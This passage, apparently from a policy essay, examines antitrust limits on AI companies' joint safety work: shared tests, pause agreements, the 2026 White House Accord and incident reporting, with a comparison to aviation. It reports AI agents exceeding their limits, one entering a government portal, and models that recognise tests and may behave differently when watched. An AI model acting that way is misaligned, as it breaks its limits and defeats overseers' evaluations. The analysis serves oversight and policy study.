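Companies should be free to leave without a penalty. But FEMA's notice period of 15 calendar days is shorter than a wait of 15 working days, so company A could give notice when its model was ready and skip the last few days of the wait. The contract can prevent this by applying the old terms to any test that has already begun. FEMA similarly held companies to obligations they had taken on before leaving, and asked them to delete competitively sensitive information unless they had to keep it as a record. Since engineers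 will still remember what they read, the limits on how they use the information should continue after the company leaves.

A serious incident should trigger a new review within, say, ten working days, but it should not automatically extend the measure. If A's agents escape through a fault that the joint test was supposed to catch, the companies need a better test more than a longer wait. If an outsider's agents cause the incident, offering the outsider the test may help more than restricting A, B and C further.

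A, B and C could prepare for this by using FEMA's separate plans as a model. They could write a plan for joint investigations of incidents, have it reviewed in advance and leave it inactive until an incident occurs. The monitor would then activate it for 30 days, and any extension would need a new justification.

### When safety talks become commercial

One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection warned of a "slippery slope" if companies coordinate explicitly without an exemption or guidance. Competitively sensitive information on the agenda is the obvious warning sign.

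Other signs are easier to miss. An engineer who asks when a fix will reach customers may learn a launch date. Product managers may start to attend, or meetings may become more frequent just before launches. The monitor should also look for changes in the companies' commercial decisions after each exchange. If B mentions a delay on Monday and A cancels a price cut on Wednesday, the monitor should suspend the exchange and find out whether the two are connected.

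When a discussion turns commercial, a lawyer should stop it at once, and the minutes should record who objected. A company that attends an anticompetitive meeting without publicly distancing itself can be liable even if it does not act on what it heard, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel. If the companies have already reached an improper understanding, the first to report it may escape punishment, as Daimler did in the AdBlue case.

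## Where the justification of AI arrangements is weak

Developers A, B and C now have a justification, a reviewed plan and a monitor. Real AI companies have published much less about their joint work. Five of their arrangements are public enough to compare with the steps that A, B and C took: the 2025 cross-evaluation, the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, Project Glasswing, the pacing statements of September 2026 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

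### What the Accord commits companies to

President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company agrees to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

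1. It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

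The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord adds that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Google and Meta could therefore hire different auditors, run different tests and both keep their word. AI Central, a blog critical of the large developers, found no deadlines in the 308-word document and no consequences for a company that ignores it.

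A company can adopt all four layers without its rivals, so the layers hardly need a joint justification. The regular meetings do need one, but they are the least defined part of the Accord. It does not specify who may attend, what the companies may tell each other, or whether anyone has to follow the standards they agree on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the signing that developers were "moving together as one". He was talking about combining safety with innovation, but the phrase is awkward for companies that subscribers are suing over an alleged agreement.

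Trump's signature does not protect the meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set a formal procedure for granting it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act now provides such a procedure, but the Accord did not use it.

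It is also unclear how much the Accord changes. AI Central says that every leading developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. This is a little too dismissive, because in October OpenAI was still finalising contracts to embed outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But before it signed the Accord, OpenAI had already promised to admit them, so the Accord may not have caused that improvement either.

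The Accord's history may explain why its terms are so light. 李 reports that the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg publicly objected. Both men signed the Accord, which Zuckerberg called "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open.

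### Five arrangements compared

In the table, "absent" means that the public text or an official's statement shows a gap. "Nothing published found" means that the companies may have done the work but kept it private.

| Arrangement | Is the measure defined? | Is the counterfactual stated? | Is evidence published? | Were less restrictive options considered? | Are outsiders' interests addressed? | Was there outside review? |
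|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025 cross-evaluation** | Yes | Partly: no count of serious flaws the owner had missed | Yes | Partly: Anthropic discussed releasing test materials openly | Partly: anyone can read the results | Nothing published found |
| **Frontier Model Forum exchange** | Partly: the full agreement is not public | Nothing published found | Partly: general claims, no figures | Nothing published found | Partly: the Forum plans a trial with non-members | Nothing published found |
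| **Project Glasswing** | Partly: admission criteria are unclear | Nothing published found | Partly: claims about the weaknesses the model found | Nothing published found | Partly: repairs to shared software help everyone, but rivals lack access | Nothing published found |
| **September 2026 pacing statements** | Absent: no limit, trigger or end date | Partly: a general argument about competitive pressure | Partly: reports on the July attack | Partly: embedded evaluators, government mediation | Partly: public safety, with nothing published found on subscribers' losses | Absent: no AI company had approached the Antitrust Division by 17 September |
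| **White House Accord** | Partly: four layers, but no rules for the meetings | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: the White House took part, with no published competition review found |

The cross-evaluation is the best justified of the five arrangements, and it was also the least restrictive, since nobody delayed a product. The pacing statements could lead to the largest restriction, but they don't define it. That omission is understandable in an essay that opens a discussion, though it would be a serious fault in an agreement.

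None of the five arrangements has a full account of what each company would have done alone. The companies could fill this gap fairly easily. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably know which of the flaws described in their 2025 reports were new to them, and Forum members can count the jailbreaks they first learned of from a rival.

AI arrangements also lack strong outside review. Singh suggested a business review letter for Glasswing, in which the Justice Department could examine how long the exclusive access should last and whether partners use the model only for security. She also wanted the review to prevent the group's best practices from becoming industry standards that keep others out. A favourable letter would be public, and none has appeared.

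Government involvement does not always give outsiders more information. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the voluntary framework under which federal agencies review frontier models. A developer cannot persuade its critics by citing a review if the rules for that review are confidential.

### The developers hold the data

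Some of these gaps come from haste or secrecy. Others would remain even if every company published everything it had agreed to, because the evidence on AI risk is itself weak and much of it belongs to the companies that want to act together.

According to Fladgate, Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Outsiders had known of only a few. One OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics in June, but the public did not learn of it until the prime minister revealed it on 23 September. Piper Alderman reports that the Australian government later called the disclosure of the incident inadequate, and that a review recommended the government consider compulsory reporting within fixed time limits.

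This matters for a joint measure because the companies choose which incidents to cite. A developer that wants a pause can publish its most alarming case, while one that opposes a pause can withhold similar cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats developers' control of important information as an obstacle for governments.

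Embedded evaluators could correct this if they are free to report what they find. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive company information. Two said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva. The public cannot tell who is right, but the dispute may make other employees more careful about talking to evaluators.

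Evaluators can also depend financially on the developers they evaluate. The American Conservative, which is hostile to Anthropic's proposals, reports that the company will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If that figure is correct, Accenture could lose an average of $200 million a year by displeasing Anthropic. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could help by certifying auditors. However, 李 reports that Beth Barnes, who runs METR, is a possible scientific adviser, so the authority would need rules for decisions that affect an adviser's own organisation.

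### Tests measure effort as well as danger

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but proving that a model lacks one is much harder, because the testers may have stopped too early. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes attempts to trick two models, released six months apart, into helping with biological misuse. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many questions for the first model and more than seven hours for the second.

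The second model was clearly harder to break. But a team that stopped after an hour would have reported that the first model was unsafe and the second was safe, although longer testing broke both. A report on a joint test should therefore state how many hours the testers spent, what tools they had and whether they were still finding flaws when they stopped. Otherwise, a developer could agree to a shared test and then pass it by giving the testers very little time.

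More hours of testing help less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested early versions of the model for signs of misalignment. Apollo found no glaring cases, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo thought it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

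Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this finding, which also means that a good result was weaker evidence than it looked, because nobody knew how the model would have behaved if it had thought the situation was real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common across the industry for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

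Joint testing can reduce the risk that one developer's tests miss a fault, since rivals bring more methods and more people. It may do little about the risk that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. If the model can detect that every team's scenarios are artificial, five teams can all record the same good behaviour and wrongly conclude that it will continue in real use.

### Incidents without a rate

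Since AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, developers have to learn from smaller incidents, but the published figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks agents carried out. Suppose agents broke their limits 30,000 times in a year. That is one incident per thousand tasks if they carried out 30 million tasks, but one per 100,000 if they carried out three billion. The reported tens of thousands of incidents fit either case, though the safety problem might be a hundred times worse in the first.

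Developers would also need to know how small incidents relate to large ones. When an agent ignores an instruction to stop, this may be an early sign of something much worse, or the agent may have misread a badly written command. Companies could learn more by agreeing on categories of incidents and reporting the number per million tasks. They would have to publish these figures through an intermediary, since the number of tasks is commercially valuable information.

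### One word, several thresholds

Companies that agree to act when a model becomes "dangerous" can mean different things by that word. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Under Meta's framework of the same year, the company was to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome.

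Suppose a new model gives novices this help, and another company's free model already does. The new model reaches OpenAI's threshold, because nothing in 2021 could do the same. It probably doesn't reach Meta's, because the help is no longer unique. If each company promised to pause whenever one of its models crossed the company's own threshold, OpenAI would have to pause and Meta could continue.

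The companies also need to agree on the burden of proof. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. A company that waits for such evidence would act later, even if it defined High the same way. The companies' existing policies are not precise enough to settle the threshold and the burden of proof, but a joint measure can fix both in its contract, as the draft pause did with its five escapes in 100 runs.

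### How US airlines share safety data

Commercial aviation has worked on the same problem for much longer. The US government and the industry founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1998, after two airliner crashes in 1996 killed 340 people. It brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. The team aimed to cut the rate of deaths by 80% in ten years.

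At first the team studied past accidents. Since 2007 it has also used a national programme that pools data from ordinary flights, including flight-recorder data, radar tracks and voluntary reports by pilots and other staff. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data and removes names. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings, for example, with the combined rate, but it cannot see a competitor's rate.

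The team chooses measures in a fairly systematic way:

1. Experts break an accident down into the events that led to it and list measures that might have prevented it.
2. They rate each measure on how well it would have worked, how confident they are of that, and how relevant it will be to future flights.
3. Another group estimates cost and feasibility, and the team adopts the measures that promise the largest reduction in risk for the effort.
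4. Analysts follow the data to see whether the measures are in place and the danger is falling.

The FAA says that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The fall is well supported, because fatal crashes are hard to hide and a separate federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates them. How much of the fall the team achieved is much less certain, because the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and we can't observe what would have happened without the programme.

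Terrain warning devices, which tell pilots that they are about to fly into a hillside, are a good example. They were among the team's first measures, but the FAA also made them compulsory in 2000, with a deadline in 2005. Airlines would have installed them anyway, so the joint programme at most helped them do so sooner or better.

Pooled data also has to lead to action. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The Safety Board found records of 15,214 occasions when helicopters and airliners had come fairly close to each other there in a little over three years, including 85 very close calls. Despite these warning signs, the helicopter route stayed open until the crash.

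Even so, aviation has conditions that AI lacks. Most importantly, people can count the harm. If US airlines make ten million flights a year and have one fatal accident per five million flights, they can expect 20 fatal accidents in ten years. After an 83% reduction they would expect about three, and few people would attribute that drop to chance.

Suppose AI developers release 60 frontier models in ten years, each with the 3.6% risk of a severe incident from the earlier pause example. Without a joint measure, there is still an 11% chance of no severe incident. If a joint measure cuts the risk from each model by 83%, that chance rises to 69%. A decade without a severe incident would therefore be encouraging, but it would not prove that the measure worked, and the last models would have little in common with the first.

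Airline staff can also usually report an honest mistake without punishment, and federal rules keep much of the voluntarily reported data confidential. AI has few comparable protections. Australia's review recommended exploring some, but Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not address limits on how officials may use what companies report.

The FAA sits on the team and can turn a good measure into a rule for every airline, and the Safety Board can investigate a crash whether or not the airline agrees. The AI companies' planned standards authority would have neither power. Some investigators with legal powers do examine AI companies. The FTC has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others and, according to AI Central, plans to compel executives to testify. But the FTC enforces the law and might sue the companies, so they speak to it more guardedly than they would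 to an agency that only looks for the cause of an accident.

Some of these conditions could exist within a year or two. Singh describes plans for a centre under the Department of Homeland Security where AI companies would share threat information. If the centre also collected reports of near misses, removed names from them and protected the people who sent them, it would resemble the aviation programme in the way that is easiest to copy.

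### Can a light arrangement do without all this?

Developers can reasonably reply that aviation built its programme over decades, while AI companies have only begun to cooperate. If each early experiment had needed a cost estimate, a study of alternatives and a government letter, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have tested each other's models, and the public would know less about those models. Legal uncertainty can already discourage cooperation, as Felstead argues, and one contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection accepts this but opposes an exemption.

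Preparing a full justification adds proportionally more to the cost of a small measure than to that of a large one. If the work by lawyers and economists costs $200,000, it adds 20% to the cost of a joint test that uses $1 million of staff time, which might well stop the project. It adds only 0.005% to the $4 billion that the two-month pause costs users.

The reply therefore holds for a single test of models already on sale, especially if both companies publish the results. It also holds for warnings about attacks, where a completed form is enough and delay does damage, and for the Accord's four layers, which don't limit anyone's products and which each company can adopt alone. In these cases, a document of a page or two should be enough to cover what the companies will share, what they will keep to themselves and when the arrangement ends.

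The objection that preparing a justification is too burdensome fails for a pause, for a pass mark that other companies cannot avoid, and for regular access to rivals' unreleased models. These measures can cost customers and competitors far more than a justification costs the developers. If a few months of preparation would deter the companies from such a measure, they probably do not think its benefits are very large.

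Glasswing falls in between. A long review before the project started could have left serious weaknesses open to attackers, but Anthropic could have requested a review the same week it started the project. Each month of exclusive access makes urgency a weaker excuse for having no review.

Light arrangements can also become more demanding without anyone deciding that they should. The Accord's signatories might begin by exchanging good practices at meetings. Cloud providers might then expect their customers to follow those practices, and Congress might later write them into law. AI Central suspects that this is the purpose, since the signatories would have written rules they already met. Whatever the purpose, the companies should prepare the full justification as soon as a recommendation becomes a condition of doing business, while smaller developers can still object to it.
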